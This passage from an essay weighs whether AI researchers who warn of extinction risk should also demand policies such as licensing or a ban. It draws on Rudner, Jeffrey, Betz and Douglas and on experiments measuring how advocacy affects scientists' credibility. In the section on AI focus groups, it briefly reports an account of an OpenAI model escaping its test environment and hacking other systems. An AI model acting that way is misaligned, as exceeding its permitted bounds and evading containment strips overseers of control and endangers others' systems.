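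### Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey accepted most of Rudner's reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that if scientists have to make value judgements to accept hypotheses, they should stop accepting hypotheses. In his view, their job is to work out how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

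Jeffrey uses the example of a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample give some probability that the whole batch is free of active virus. A doctor has to decide whether to inoculate a child with it, and a vet whether to inoculate a pet monkey. The probability might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child. If a scientist accepts the hypothesis that the batch is virus-free for both uses, the doctor may take too great a risk. If the scientist applies the strictest standard to both and rejects the hypothesis, the vet wastes good vaccine. A scientist who reports the probability instead lets the doctor and the vet each decide whether it is high enough.

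Jeffrey's advice to the two scientists above would be to publish the 5%, so both could write the same sentence. A legislator who agrees with the second scientist about M will want to act on it, and one who agrees with the first won't. Deciding whether to act still takes a value judgement, but now the legislator, who answers to voters, makes it. Jeffrey's remedy would also have required the signers of the 2023 statement to give a probability, which they left out.

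Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so must have judged the evidence for it good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view. Another difficulty was that textbooks present the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability to them. Jeffrey admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to his view.

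Jeffrey is right that a person can have 5% confidence in a claim without first accepting a further hypothesis about that degree of confidence. But a scientist who publishes the figure has to decide when to stop checking it, and an extra month of checking is worth more if a wrong figure could do great harm. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Steele grants that Rudner's critics had a point but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Steele's case depends partly on the difference between private and public decisions, which Rudner did not develop in the original argument.

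### When no agreed method gives a probability

A vaccine batch is an easy case because scientists can test a sample, but they have no sample of civilisations that built advanced AI. To estimate the probability of extinction, they have to combine guesses about what future systems will be able to do, how companies will use them and how governments will respond. One competent researcher could arrive at 0.1% and another at 20% without either making an identifiable mistake.

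Jeffrey knew that his proposal needed a satisfactory theory of probability. He noted that many leading statisticians of his day thought no numerical probability could be justified in some cases, which does not mean that the probability is zero. If extinction from AI is such a case, a scientist who wants to follow Jeffrey has a few options, but none is very comfortable.

A scientist who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% can publish the figure as a personal degree of belief. This is honest, but the figure then mainly describes the scientist, and a newspaper reader may take it for a measurement like the failure rate of a vaccine. The figure is also ambiguous unless the scientist explains what it assumes. A 5% chance of extinction if governments do nothing is a different estimate from a 5% chance that allows for the laws they will probably pass, and the first is more useful to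 a legislator deciding whether to pass one.

The scientist could instead publish the whole range, but a range from 0.1% to 20% includes both thresholds in the table, 1% and 10%, so neither a cautious legislator nor a bolder one could use it to decide whether to act. Narrowing the range by excluding far-fetched scenarios would raise Rudner's problem again, because the scientist would have to decide how far-fetched a scenario must be to exclude it.

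The scientist could also decide without using p at all. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule called minimax, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of warning is a false alarm, a loss of 1, while the worst outcome of silence is a loss of 9 or 99. Under minimax, both scientists should therefore warn, and so should anyone who thinks a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. But the same reasoning would justify a warning about any catastrophe a person can imagine, however far-fetched. Jeffrey called minimax a counsel of extreme pessimism. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but complained that nobody had explained when. Whether the possibility of extinction from AI warrants such caution is again partly a question of values.

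Jeffrey's reply therefore works badly for AI risk, though it works well for dangers with a track record. It still requires scientists to separate what they believe from what they recommend, and a reader learns more from "my own estimate is 5%, and colleagues range from 0.1% to 20%" than from a warning alone.

### Betz's hedges and Douglas's objection

The German philosopher Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013 without requiring scientists to state a probability. In his view, they can always weaken a claim until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt. They can say that an outcome is possible, that it follows from certain assumptions, or that they don't know. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* calls these hedges and finds many in official American advice on COVID-19 vaccines, such as the claim that vaccination "may" protect against infection without symptoms.

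Betz takes the IPCC as his model. Its guidance to authors distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a process that scientists hardly understand to one for which they can give a full probability distribution, and recommends a suitable kind of statement for each. An author who knows very little can say so. Betz wants advice to be as certain as the statement that coal burns, which no policymaker would bother to doubt.

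Douglas had already objected that scientists must still judge whether their account of the uncertainty is accurate enough, and that this judgement depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be. Betz replied that if a claim is weak enough, the remaining doubt makes no practical difference. Betz's argument is the stronger one, but very safe claims are often useless. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* gives the example of a forecast that the average surface temperature will change by between −5 °C and 15 °C over the next century.

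For AI, a suitably hedged claim might be "Nobody has shown that advanced AI could not cause human extinction". This is about as certain as Betz could want, but it is true whether the probability of extinction is one in two or one in a billion, and the same could be said of many other technologies. A scientist who publishes it in a newspaper has chosen it over many equally certain claims, presumably because it seems to deserve attention. Betz could answer that defenders of the value-free ideal always allowed values to guide the choice of topic. That is fair, but issuing a public warning is mostly a matter of choosing a topic.

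*To Hedge or Not to Hedge* rejects Betz's defence of the value-free ideal but still recommends hedging on political grounds. Governments use scientific claims to justify coercing people, so those claims should rest on standards of evidence that people share. This seems a better reason to hedge warnings about AI than the hope of removing values altogether, because a proposed prohibition would coerce many people who do not share the signers' view of how much evidence is enough.

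According to the philosopher Matthew Brown, most specialists now reject the ideal of value-free science, although the question isn't completely settled. As an alternative, Douglas (2021), in *The Rightful Place of Science*, distinguishes two roles for values. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason for a conclusion. In an indirect role, it helps a scientist decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Douglas accepts only the indirect role when scientists judge evidence. A researcher may therefore say "so many people could die that I think this evidence is enough for a warning", but may not conclude that AI is dangerous because that conclusion would help to pass a treaty, or that it is safe because a treaty would be expensive.

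Readers can test this by asking a scientist what evidence would change the conclusion. A scientist whose values play only an indirect role should be able to answer, even if the answer sets a high standard of evidence, whereas one who is protecting a policy may have no answer.

### Does a demand misuse expertise?

Douglas accepts the old rule that descriptive claims alone cannot support a claim about what people ought to do, so she does not think scientists can derive policy from facts. Rejecting the value-free ideal therefore does not answer the charge that scientists who sign policy demands misuse their authority.

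The charge is roughly that people listen to AI researchers because they know about AI, but justifying a prohibition also requires knowing whether governments could enforce it and whether it would be worth what people would lose by it. A degree in machine learning gives nobody special knowledge of either, so researchers who put their titles beside a demand are using trust they earned in one subject to persuade people about others.

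The arithmetic partly supports the charge. For the second scientist, with M at 99 and p at 5%, the danger carries an expected loss of 4.95. Suppose that a prohibition would forfeit benefits worth 3, whether or not the danger is real. It would be worthwhile if it removed four fifths of the risk, which would reduce the expected loss by almost 4, but not if it removed only half, which would reduce it by about 2.5. Two researchers who agree about p and M, and would sign the same warning, can thus disagree about a prohibition because they disagree about enforcement or about what a delayed medicine is worth.

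Pielke's complaint about stealth advocacy adds little to the charge that researchers go beyond their expertise when they demand policies, because a researcher who signs a demand openly as a demand has not pretended that science requires it. The charge also separates demands from warnings less than its supporters suppose. Warnings go beyond machine learning too, since a researcher who gives a 5% probability of extinction has also made guesses about governments and companies. And machine learning is sometimes relevant to remedies. Someone who knows how a model's abilities depend on computing power can tell a legislator which dangerous models a licensing threshold would miss. AI researchers know something about both the danger and the remedies, but there is a good deal about each that they don't know.

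AI researchers have no more authority than anyone else on how to weigh one person's cure against another's safety, and they misuse their standing if they offer it as a reason to accept their answer. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, proposes that advisers state values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and design several policy packages for different social goals. An AI researcher could write that a government that wants outside experts to examine every very large model before release will need a law requiring it, because a voluntary scheme leaves out any company that refuses. This is Weber's advice about means to a given end. It is more useful than a warning alone, and readers can use it without accepting the researcher's goals.

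### Whether scientists have a duty to speak

Scientists who keep quiet also affect what happens. Douglas points out that making a claim too early, making it too late, and saying nothing while waiting for more evidence all carry risks.

Her main example is the earthquake that killed about 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009. Beforehand, a public official said that a series of small tremors was making a major earthquake less likely, and claimed to have the support of a commission of scientists. Experts on the commission knew that tremors in that region made a major earthquake more likely, but they did not correct him. Many residents usually spent the night in the town square when there were tremors, but some stayed at home because of what the official had said. Prosecutors traced 30 deaths to this change of habit. A court convicted the experts, but their convictions were later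 overturned. Scientists around the world protested that Italy was punishing the experts for failing to predict an earthquake, but the judge had made clear that this was not the charge.

L'Aquila is good evidence for a duty to correct false reassurance. It does not show that the experts should have demanded an evacuation, because the residents needed an accurate account of the risk and already knew how to act on it. AI researchers would have a similar duty if a company claimed scientific support for saying that its system could not escape human control, and they knew otherwise.

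A second defence of speaking out is that experts are citizens. Few people would deny a computer scientist the right to sign a petition, but organisers usually want the signature because it belongs to a computer scientist. Douglas holds that expert advisers answer to other experts for their accuracy and to the public for their value judgements, so they should make those judgements visible. A researcher who openly demands a prohibition has made at least some of them visible. One who signs a warning that makes no demands has also weighed false alarms against missed dangers, but readers cannot see how.

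Some demands also follow from the risk together with values that nearly everyone shares. If the probability of danger is 5%, then under the threshold formula, anyone who thinks a missed danger is at least 20 times as bad as a false alarm should warn. People who put the ratio at 50, 99 or 1,000 would therefore all warn, despite their disagreement. People with different values can also agree on a demand if it requires little sacrifice and prevents something everybody dreads. This is probably true of a rule forbidding AI systems to launch nuclear weapons, but not of a prohibition on superintelligence, because people who all want to survive still disagree about how much to give up for a small reduction in risk.

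None of this supports a duty to warn at every opportunity. A scientist who warns at a threshold of 1% would have to speak up about every danger with a probability of 2%, and on average only one in fifty of those dangers would turn out to be real. Each false alarm would make people less likely to listen. If this more than doubled the harm from a false alarm, from 1 to 2.1, the threshold would pass 2% and the scientist should say nothing about these dangers. The case for a duty to speak is strongest when the scientist knows something that others do not and silence would leave them misinformed. Many signers of a letter about AI are repeating what others have already said, so they can hardly have a strict duty to sign, though they may have good reasons to.

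### Objections to the honest broker

Honest brokers don't escape these problems by laying out the options and letting others choose, because somebody has to decide which options to include. In the earlier licensing example, every option on the legislator's list except leaving the law alone would place a new burden on developers. The list included no subsidy to speed up AI that might cure diseases, and no public takeover of the companies. AI enthusiasts and socialists could both fairly complain that the broker had narrowed their choice. Adding their proposals would help, but no scientific finding determines where the list should end.

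Pielke has a partial answer, since he assigned brokering mainly to committees. A committee with varied members will probably think of more options than one person and notice more of the hidden value judgements. Douglas also recommends varied committees, and wants them to publish the values behind their conclusions. She adds that other experts must check whether a committee acted on the values it professed. The public is unlikely to notice, for example, if a committee that claims to care greatly about human health relies on animal studies known to be insensitive to the chemical in question. These safeguards make an honest broker fairer but not neutral.

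The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that experts should stop claiming to serve "the public interest", since no analyst has the time, information or neutral standpoint to identify it. Dotson explains that Lindblom instead favored the "thoughtful partisan", who admits to serving some interests and values rather than others but, unlike an issue advocate, tries to help opposing groups solve a problem together.

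Dotson's best example is the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute. Companies in the state pay fees for using toxic chemicals, and the institute's scientists work with them to find cheaper and safer substitutes. The scientists have a side, because they want companies to use less of these chemicals, but they do not have to win an argument about exactly how dangerous each one is. An AI researcher who favours strict licensing could similarly develop safety tests cheap enough for companies to adopt voluntarily. Opponents of licensing might accept those tests without changing their minds about the risk.

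Dotson concedes that this approach tends to produce small steps. That may be enough for toxic chemicals, where each substitution does some good. It is less reassuring for a researcher who expects one sudden and irreversible disaster, as some signers of the AI statements do. Pielke can also reply that his scheme leaves scientists free to be partisans. According to the publisher's description, *The Honest Broker* sets out a range of roles for scientists to consider and does not prescribe one. Pielke asks them to choose knowingly and not disguise the choice, which a thoughtful partisan could accept.

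### A difference in kind and a difference in degree

A description is a different kind of sentence from a prescription. "Advanced AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction" might be true even if prohibiting it would be a terrible policy. Rudner's argument is compatible with this distinction, and Douglas, who rejects the value-free ideal, still insists on it.

Publishing a warning differs only in degree from publishing a demand for a prohibition. Anyone who issues a warning has judged that the evidence is good enough and the subject important enough to justify the risk of a false alarm. Someone who demands a prohibition has usually made the same judgements, and has also judged what burdens it would impose, who should bear them and whether it would work. The difference can be large, as between a hedged estimate and a call for an indefinite ban, or small, as between an unqualified warning of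 extinction and a request that governments study the problem.

A researcher who declines to sign demands because they believe scientists must keep values out of their public statements should also decline to sign most warnings, since these involve value judgements too. A more defensible reason to sign a warning but not a demand is that the demand depends on judgements about costs and enforcement that the researcher may be in no position to make.

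## Experiments that compare informing with recommending

Readers may not notice or mind whether a scientist is describing a danger or demanding a policy. Comparing real scientists cannot show whether advocacy affects trust, because those who campaign also differ from those who stay quiet in fame, temperament and subject, and any of these could explain a difference in public trust. Surveys that ask whether scientists should advocate cannot show this either, because people may approve of advocacy in general but still resent a particular demand.

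In these experiments, researchers invent a scientist, write several versions of the same message and give each reader one version at random. If one group of readers then trusts the scientist less than another, the difference must come from the wording or from chance.

### One scientist, six Facebook posts

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran such an experiment on climate change, published in 2017 as *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* According to Krisch, in *The Science of Science Advocacy*, 1,235 Americans took part. Each read a short biography of the fictional Dr Dave Wilson and one Facebook post in which he publicised an interview about his work.

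The team wrote six posts that ranged from stating facts to saying what people ought to do. The climate scientist Simon Donner had proposed placing scientists' statements on such a continuum. Kotcher, Vraga and colleagues (2014) explained in *Scientists as communicators* that this model predicts a greater risk to a scientist's credibility the further a statement goes toward saying what people ought to do.

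In the mildest post, Wilson reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had recently passed 400 parts per million. In a second, he described the risks and impacts of climate change, the content of a risk-only statement. In a third, he set out the pros and cons of different policies, as an honest broker would. In a fourth, he called for a "strong effort" against climate change but named no policy, much like the signers of the one-sentence AI statement of 2023. In the remaining two, he acted as an issue advocate, calling in one for strict limits on carbon emissions from coal power plants and in the other for building more nuclear power plants.

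Readers then rated Wilson on nine traits. Three concern competence (expert, competent, intelligent), three concern integrity (trustworthy, honest, sincere) and three concern goodwill (sensitive, concerned about society, caring about society). The credibility score is the average of the nine ratings. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) later reused this score in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*.

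Wilson lost credibility only when he called for nuclear power, and Eos reported that the loss was small. Calling for limits on coal plants did not reduce his credibility. Readers found him equally credible when he reported a finding, compared policies as an honest broker would, or called for action in general.

These results do not fit the continuum well. Asking for nuclear power plants takes about as much normative judgement as asking for limits on coal plants, yet only one of the two requests hurt Wilson's credibility. Readers noticed that he was advocating but mostly did not hold it against him. Climate Access' *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, a summary of the study, notes that they saw more political motivation and more intent to persuade in some of the stronger posts.

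dana1981 (2017), in *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility*, suggested the usual explanation for the nuclear result, that Americans rather disliked nuclear power. This is plausible, but the experiment included only two specific policies, which also differ in other ways. For instance, readers may have thought that a climate scientist knows more about emissions than about reactors.

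One of Kotcher's co-authors wrote in The Conversation that conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. Some of the distrust that scientists attribute to advocacy may therefore exist before they say anything about policy.

The team also tested whether the post affected readers' opinions of the scientific community as a whole, and Eos reported almost no change. This was a weak test, because few people would revise their opinion of a profession after reading one Facebook post by a stranger.

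Donner wrote a commentary to accompany the study. According to the publisher's release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), he welcomed the findings but said scientists should not take them as "a green light" to say or do anything without considering the repercussions for themselves, other scientists and the audience. The experiment's omissions support his caution. Wilson never made a partisan statement, spoke at a rally or broke the law, and no institution made a statement on his behalf. He was also an older white man, and the researchers suspected that a woman or a nonwhite scientist might have had less freedom to advocate.

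### Compulsory flu shots and coastal building

The nuclear result suggested that the choice of policy matters more than the act of recommending one. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested this in a larger experiment, reported in *Controversy matters*. 2,453 American adults read an extract from a newspaper article by the same Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. On each topic, some readers saw only a warning about the danger, while others saw the warning followed by a proposal for either a mild or a contentious law.

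On flu, the mild proposal was to put up signs about hand washing in restaurants and public buildings, and the contentious one was to require every American to get an annual flu shot. On severe weather, Wilson proposed either better alerts or restrictions on coastal development. The table compares each proposal with the warning alone. Readers rated controversy from 1 to 5 and credibility from 1 to 8, and an asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 5% level. The credibility figures come from *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), which fixed errors in the original data without altering the conclusions.

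| Topic | Controversy, mild proposal | Change in credibility | Controversy, contentious proposal | Change in credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flu** | 1.96 | +0.22 | 3.64 | −0.38* |
| **Severe weather** | 2.36 | +0.28* | 3.20 | +0.26* |
| **Marijuana** | 2.77 | −0.05 | 3.25 | −0.17 |
| **Climate change** | 2.84 | +0.30* | 3.51 | −0.01 |

Four of the eight proposals measurably changed Wilson's credibility, and three of those four raised it. Thomas Mills's prediction that nobody can credibly inform and advocate at the same time is therefore false as a general rule. Readers may want an expert who describes a danger to say what can be done about it.

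Controversy seems to matter. On every topic, Wilson scored lower with the contentious proposal than with the mild one, by amounts ranging from 0.02 of a point for severe weather to 0.60 for flu. But controversy can't be the whole explanation, because readers found the contentious climate proposal almost as controversial as compulsory flu shots, yet it didn't lower Wilson's score compared with a warning alone.

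Beall and colleagues suggest that people object most to proposals that would affect them personally. A compulsory flu shot would affect every reader, whereas few readers own coastal land. If this explanation is right, calling for licenses to train very large AI models should pose little risk to a researcher's credibility, since the rule would bind only a handful of companies. A ban might feel more personal to someone who hopes AI will cure their illness. However, Beall and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing their results, and nobody has tested it by varying only who bears the burden.

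The team also asked readers what they thought motivated Wilson. Every proposal made readers more likely to think he wanted to persuade people, but this belief was never associated with lower credibility, and on flu and climate change it was associated with slightly higher credibility. Readers trusted him more if they thought he wanted to serve the public and less if they thought he was promoting himself. The flu mandate made them less likely to think he wanted to serve or inform the public and more likely to suspect a political motive. The researchers randomly assigned the articles but not the beliefs about motives, so this is only suggestive evidence of why the mandate hurt his credibility.

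### A warning can cost something too

In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions of scientists*, Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018) examined the answers of 808 Americans who had read only a warning from Wilson on one of the same four topics. If describing a risk without proposing a response protects credibility, these readers should have found Wilson about equally believable whatever danger he described.

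On the same 1-to-8 scale, readers of the marijuana warning rated Wilson 0.56 points lower than readers of the flu warning did. Readers of the climate warning rated him 0.33 points lower than the flu readers did, but barely lower than readers of the severe weather warning did. That 0.33-point gap was nearly as large as the drop in his rating when he demanded compulsory flu shots.

The comparison is weaker than those in the other experiments because changing the topic also changes the facts. Readers may have known from experience that flu is unpleasant. The articles also presented Wilson as an expert in public health for flu and marijuana but in meteorology for the other two. The lower scores therefore don't prove that political controversy was responsible.

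Readers inferred Wilson's politics from the danger he warned about. They thought him somewhat more liberal when he warned about climate change and more conservative when he warned about marijuana, although on average they still placed him near the middle. These guesses did not explain the loss of credibility among readers as a whole. But when the researchers analyzed liberals and conservatives separately, they found that because the marijuana warning made Wilson seem more conservative, it raised his standing with conservatives and lowered it with liberals.

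This gives some support to Pielke's doubts about experts who mean only to inform. He also expected their statements to do more damage than open advocacy, but the experiment did not test this.

### A professor who removed his garden tiles

The Dutch experiment by van Sebille and colleagues, conducted in January 2025, uses Pielke's roles. The researchers started with a real article from KlimaatHelpdesk, a website where scientists answer the public's questions about climate. One of the researchers is an ambassador for the site. The article explains that gardens full of plants keep cities cooler than tiled gardens do. The researchers attributed the article to a fictional professor, Ben van Weel, and wrote one version in which he acts as a science arbiter and another in which he acts as an issue advocate.

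As an arbiter, van Weel reports that cities would be about half a degree cooler if every garden were green, and that green gardens reduce flooding and drought. As an advocate, he reports the same facts, tells everyone to remove their tiles, and says the government should do more, perhaps with financial aid. He also mentions that he has removed his own tiles and dug a hollow to collect rainwater. Half the readers of each version saw a bar chart and the other half a photograph, which made four conditions. The analysis covers 996 Dutch adults.

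The professor's mean credibility was between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 in all four conditions, and no two conditions differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. When they ignored the pictures and compared all 491 readers of the advocate's text with all 505 readers of the arbiter's, the advocate scored higher (p = 0.005). If the two texts had the same effect on credibility, a difference at least this large would occur in about 1 in 200 such experiments.

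Calculated from the reported figures, the advocate's lead was about 0.16 of a point, or 0.18 of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.27 of a point. The standard deviations were 0.89 for the arbiter and 0.93 for the advocate, or about 0.91 when pooled. With groups of 505 and 491, the standard error of the difference is 0.91 × √(1/505 + 1/491), or about 0.058. A p-value of 0.005 corresponds to a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or about 0.16 of a point.

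If one reader of each text were picked at random, the advocate's reader would give the higher score about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. No two conditions differed significantly because each had only about 250 readers. With groups of that size, a gap of 0.16 between two conditions would have a p-value of about 0.05, but correcting for six comparisons requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.008.

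The advocate's small advantage was clearest on sensitivity, one of the goodwill traits. The two versions did not differ significantly on expertise, competence, trustworthiness or sincerity. Recommending financial aid did not visibly lower van Weel's ratings, although a professor of ecology and climate has no special knowledge of subsidies.

The advocate's text was also more personal and less formal than the arbiter's, and its author had followed his own advice. Earlier research found that people distrust climate scientists who reportedly have large carbon footprints, so the story about the tiles may have helped more than the recommendation did. The experiment cannot separate their effects, so it is better evidence that this kind of advocacy did no harm than that advocacy helps.

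Readers who cared little about climate change rated the advocate lower than the arbiter, while those who cared a lot rated the advocate higher (interaction p = 0.029). The effect was small, but a campaigner would prefer the opposite pattern, since the concerned readers were presumably already easier to convince.

Readers with gardens were also no more likely overall to feel called to make them greener after reading the advocate's text than after reading the arbiter's. Among those whose gardens were mostly tiled, and who had the most to change, slightly more felt called to do so after reading the arbiter's text, though the difference could easily be chance. This should discourage scientists who would accept some loss of credibility to gain influence, because the professor's exhortations apparently did not make him more influential.

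### What a null result rules out

Most of the comparisons in these experiments showed no significant change. This doesn't prove that nothing changed, because an experiment with too few participants can miss a small loss.

If Kotcher's team divided its readers evenly, about 206 saw each post. A comparison between two groups of that size would detect a credibility loss of 0.28 standard deviations about four times in five, but would miss a loss of 0.15 about two times in three. The experiment is therefore good evidence that calling for limits on coal plants did not badly damage Wilson's credibility, but it can't exclude minor damage.

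The experiment on four topics had groups of almost the same size, so each figure in the table has a margin of error of roughly a quarter of a point. The contentious climate proposal probably did not lower Wilson's rating by more than about 0.3 of a point. The contentious marijuana proposal could have lowered it by 0.4, as much as the flu mandate seems to have done, or raised it slightly, so this result does not show that advocacy was harmless.

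The Dutch result is more informative for its own case because the whole confidence interval lies above zero, so readers of that text did not, on average, trust the advocate less. But an average can hide a loss of trust among some readers. If half the readers of a message rated its author 0.4 of a point higher and the other half rated the author 0.4 lower, the experiment would show no average effect. The scientist would still have a problem if the second half included the legislators whose votes were needed to pass the policy.

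Small losses of credibility might also add up. If each demand lowered a signer's credibility by 0.15 of a standard deviation, the three that Bengio and Russell have each signed would lower theirs by 0.45, which is more than any loss in the table. The losses might equally fade within a week, or shrink as people got used to scientists making demands. Each experiment measured credibility once, immediately after one message, so the results can't show which of these happens.

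### From gardens and power plants to AI

No published experiment appears to have shown some readers an AI researcher describing a risk and others the same researcher demanding a policy, then compared how much each group believed the researcher. The closest studies address other questions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained concerned about its present harms, but that result concerns readers' worries, not the credibility of whoever issued the warning. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) compares themes for messages about AI. It calls the one-sentence statement of 2023 the most successful attempt so far to win attention, but finds little strong evidence that such warnings have increased public interest in regulation.

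The most suggestive evidence comes from focus groups that the consultancy Engagious held with American conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants in the first round supported six policies, including government tests of AI systems and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. They were harder to convince of the catastrophic risk itself. Liberals found warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

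For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Participants then found catastrophic risk much more plausible. This was not a randomised experiment, and the script changed in other ways between rounds. Still, these participants found the policies easier to accept than the warning, which is some evidence that describing an AI danger is not always safer than asking for a law. However, the policies were much milder than a ban on superintelligence.

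A policy's popularity may be the best guide to how much calling for it would hurt a scientist's credibility. Wilson lost credibility when he called for compulsory flu shots or nuclear power, but not when he called for limits on coal plants. If the majority support in the Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence is solid, a researcher who signs the institute's call for a prohibition may fare more as Wilson did on coal than on nuclear power. But the institute was campaigning for the prohibition, and support for an unfamiliar policy can fall once people hear the case against it.

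None of Wilson's or van Weel's readers saw an opposing case, and Beall and colleagues list the lack of a counter-message among their study's limits. In the debate over AI, opponents do answer. They may say that a signer is ignorant of economics, is seeking attention or wants to keep competitors out of the market. The experiment on motives suggests that such attacks would work, since readers who thought Wilson was promoting himself trusted him less. But a researcher who only described a risk could face the same accusations, so opposition would not necessarily widen the gap between warning and demanding action.

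The fictional scientists also had no reputation. Readers knew Wilson only from a short introduction, whereas many people already have an opinion of Altman, and some have one of Hinton. A strong reputation could protect a signer who makes one unpopular demand, or it could draw more attention to that demand. Letters also have hundreds of other signers. Agreement among many experts might reassure readers who would doubt a single expert, but Susan Rice's signature may put off a conservative, and Steve Bannon's may put off a liberal. An experiment with one author cannot show which effect is larger.

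*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* used American survey data from 2023 to 2025 and found that people viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists, chiefly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. Views of AI scientists were also less political. An AI researcher who warns of danger may therefore provoke less partisan suspicion than Wilson did on climate change, and may even gain trust by voicing fears the public already has.

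An experiment to test this directly would not be hard to design. Each of four groups of readers could see the same AI researcher either give a probability of catastrophe, endorse the one-sentence statement, ask for mandatory safety tests or call for a ban. Half of each group could also read a critic's reply, making eight versions in all. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between any two versions would take about 700 readers per version, or 5,600 in total.

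## Experiments on partisanship, overclaiming and disclosed values

Dr Wilson usually lost little or no credibility by recommending a policy, and Professor van Weel lost none on average. Other researchers have measured much larger losses when readers learned that a scientific journal had backed a presidential candidate, or saw a scientist post like a party activist or claim that a finding left politicians with no choice. People who sign a letter about AI can give similar impressions without meaning to.

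### A journal endorses a candidate

Before the 2020 US presidential election, the editors of the scientific journal *Nature* criticised Donald Trump's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic and endorsed Joe Biden. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how this news affected people's trust. In an online experiment in July and August 2021, half of the 4,260 American adults who took part read a summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot and a link. The other half read, in the same format, that *Nature* had redesigned its website and printed pages. Zhang analysed the answers of the 1,536 participants who preferred Trump and the 2,349 who preferred Biden.

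The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between people who read about the endorsement and those who read about the redesign. An asterisk marks a difference statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| ***Nature* is informed when it gives advice** | −0.85* | +0.11* |
| ***Nature* is unbiased on contentious issues** | −0.63* | +0.05 |
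| **Asked for *Nature*'s article on vaccines and new variants** | −0.29* | +0.05 |
| **US scientists are informed when they give advice** | −0.13* | +0.05 |
| **US scientists are unbiased on contentious issues** | −0.16* | +0.02 |

The losses among Trump supporters are far larger than any in the experiments on policy advocacy. Even averaged over both candidates' supporters, trust in *Nature*'s knowledge fell by about 0.27 standard deviations. If Dr Wilson had suffered a similar loss, Kotcher's team would have had nearly a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

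The endorsement hurt *Nature*'s reputation for knowledge more than its reputation for fairness. This is odd, because backing a candidate is evidence of a political preference but little evidence of whether the editors understand vaccines. Questionnaires can measure competence and integrity separately, but readers who feel that a source has taken the other side seem to rate it lower on both.

The loss of trust also changed what people did. Zhang offered participants a choice of articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus, when the Delta variant was spreading and many Americans were searching for this information. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had read about the redesign asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 22.9% of those who had read about the endorsement. Yet Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of how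 well either candidate would handle the pandemic or use scientific knowledge.

Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who were already sure it had made one. Zhang takes this as a sign that people revised their opinion of the journal after learning something about it. In a related result from 2012, Rabinovich and colleagues reported that persuasion by climate scientists harms trust more when the audience expected only information. If the same holds for AI, signing a letter should reduce trust more for a researcher known for staying out of politics than for one who has already signed several.

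The message about the endorsement also repeated *Nature*'s criticism of Trump's record, so nobody knows how Trump supporters would have reacted if the editors had published the criticism without endorsing anyone. Zhang recommends testing this. The result would help show whether a scientist who describes a failure fares better than one who also tells people what to do about it.

In a post about the experiment, *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, Zhang wrote that scientists can advocate a policy, even on climate change, without necessarily losing credibility, but that endorsing a candidate "may be one step too far".

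### From one journal to science as a whole

The last two rows of the table are evidence of spillover, because Trump supporters who read about *Nature*'s endorsement also lost some trust in American scientists in general. Their trust in scientists fell about 15% as much as their trust in *Nature* on being informed, and about 25% as much on being unbiased. Biden supporters' trust in scientists rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase. In an audience divided equally between the two camps, average trust in scientists would fall by only about 0.04 standard deviations on being informed and 0.07 on being unbiased. The endorsement widened the gap between the two camps more than it lowered overall trust in scientists.

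Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reran Zhang's analysis on the same data and got the same numbers, with a few trivial exceptions. They then tried other methods, including one that accounted for whether participants could later say which candidate *Nature* had endorsed. The loss of trust in *Nature* held up, but the evidence for a loss of trust in scientists generally became weaker.

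The endorsement also made no significant difference to whether the Trump supporters in Zhang's study believed a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. People can trust scientists a little less without changing their beliefs about the climate.

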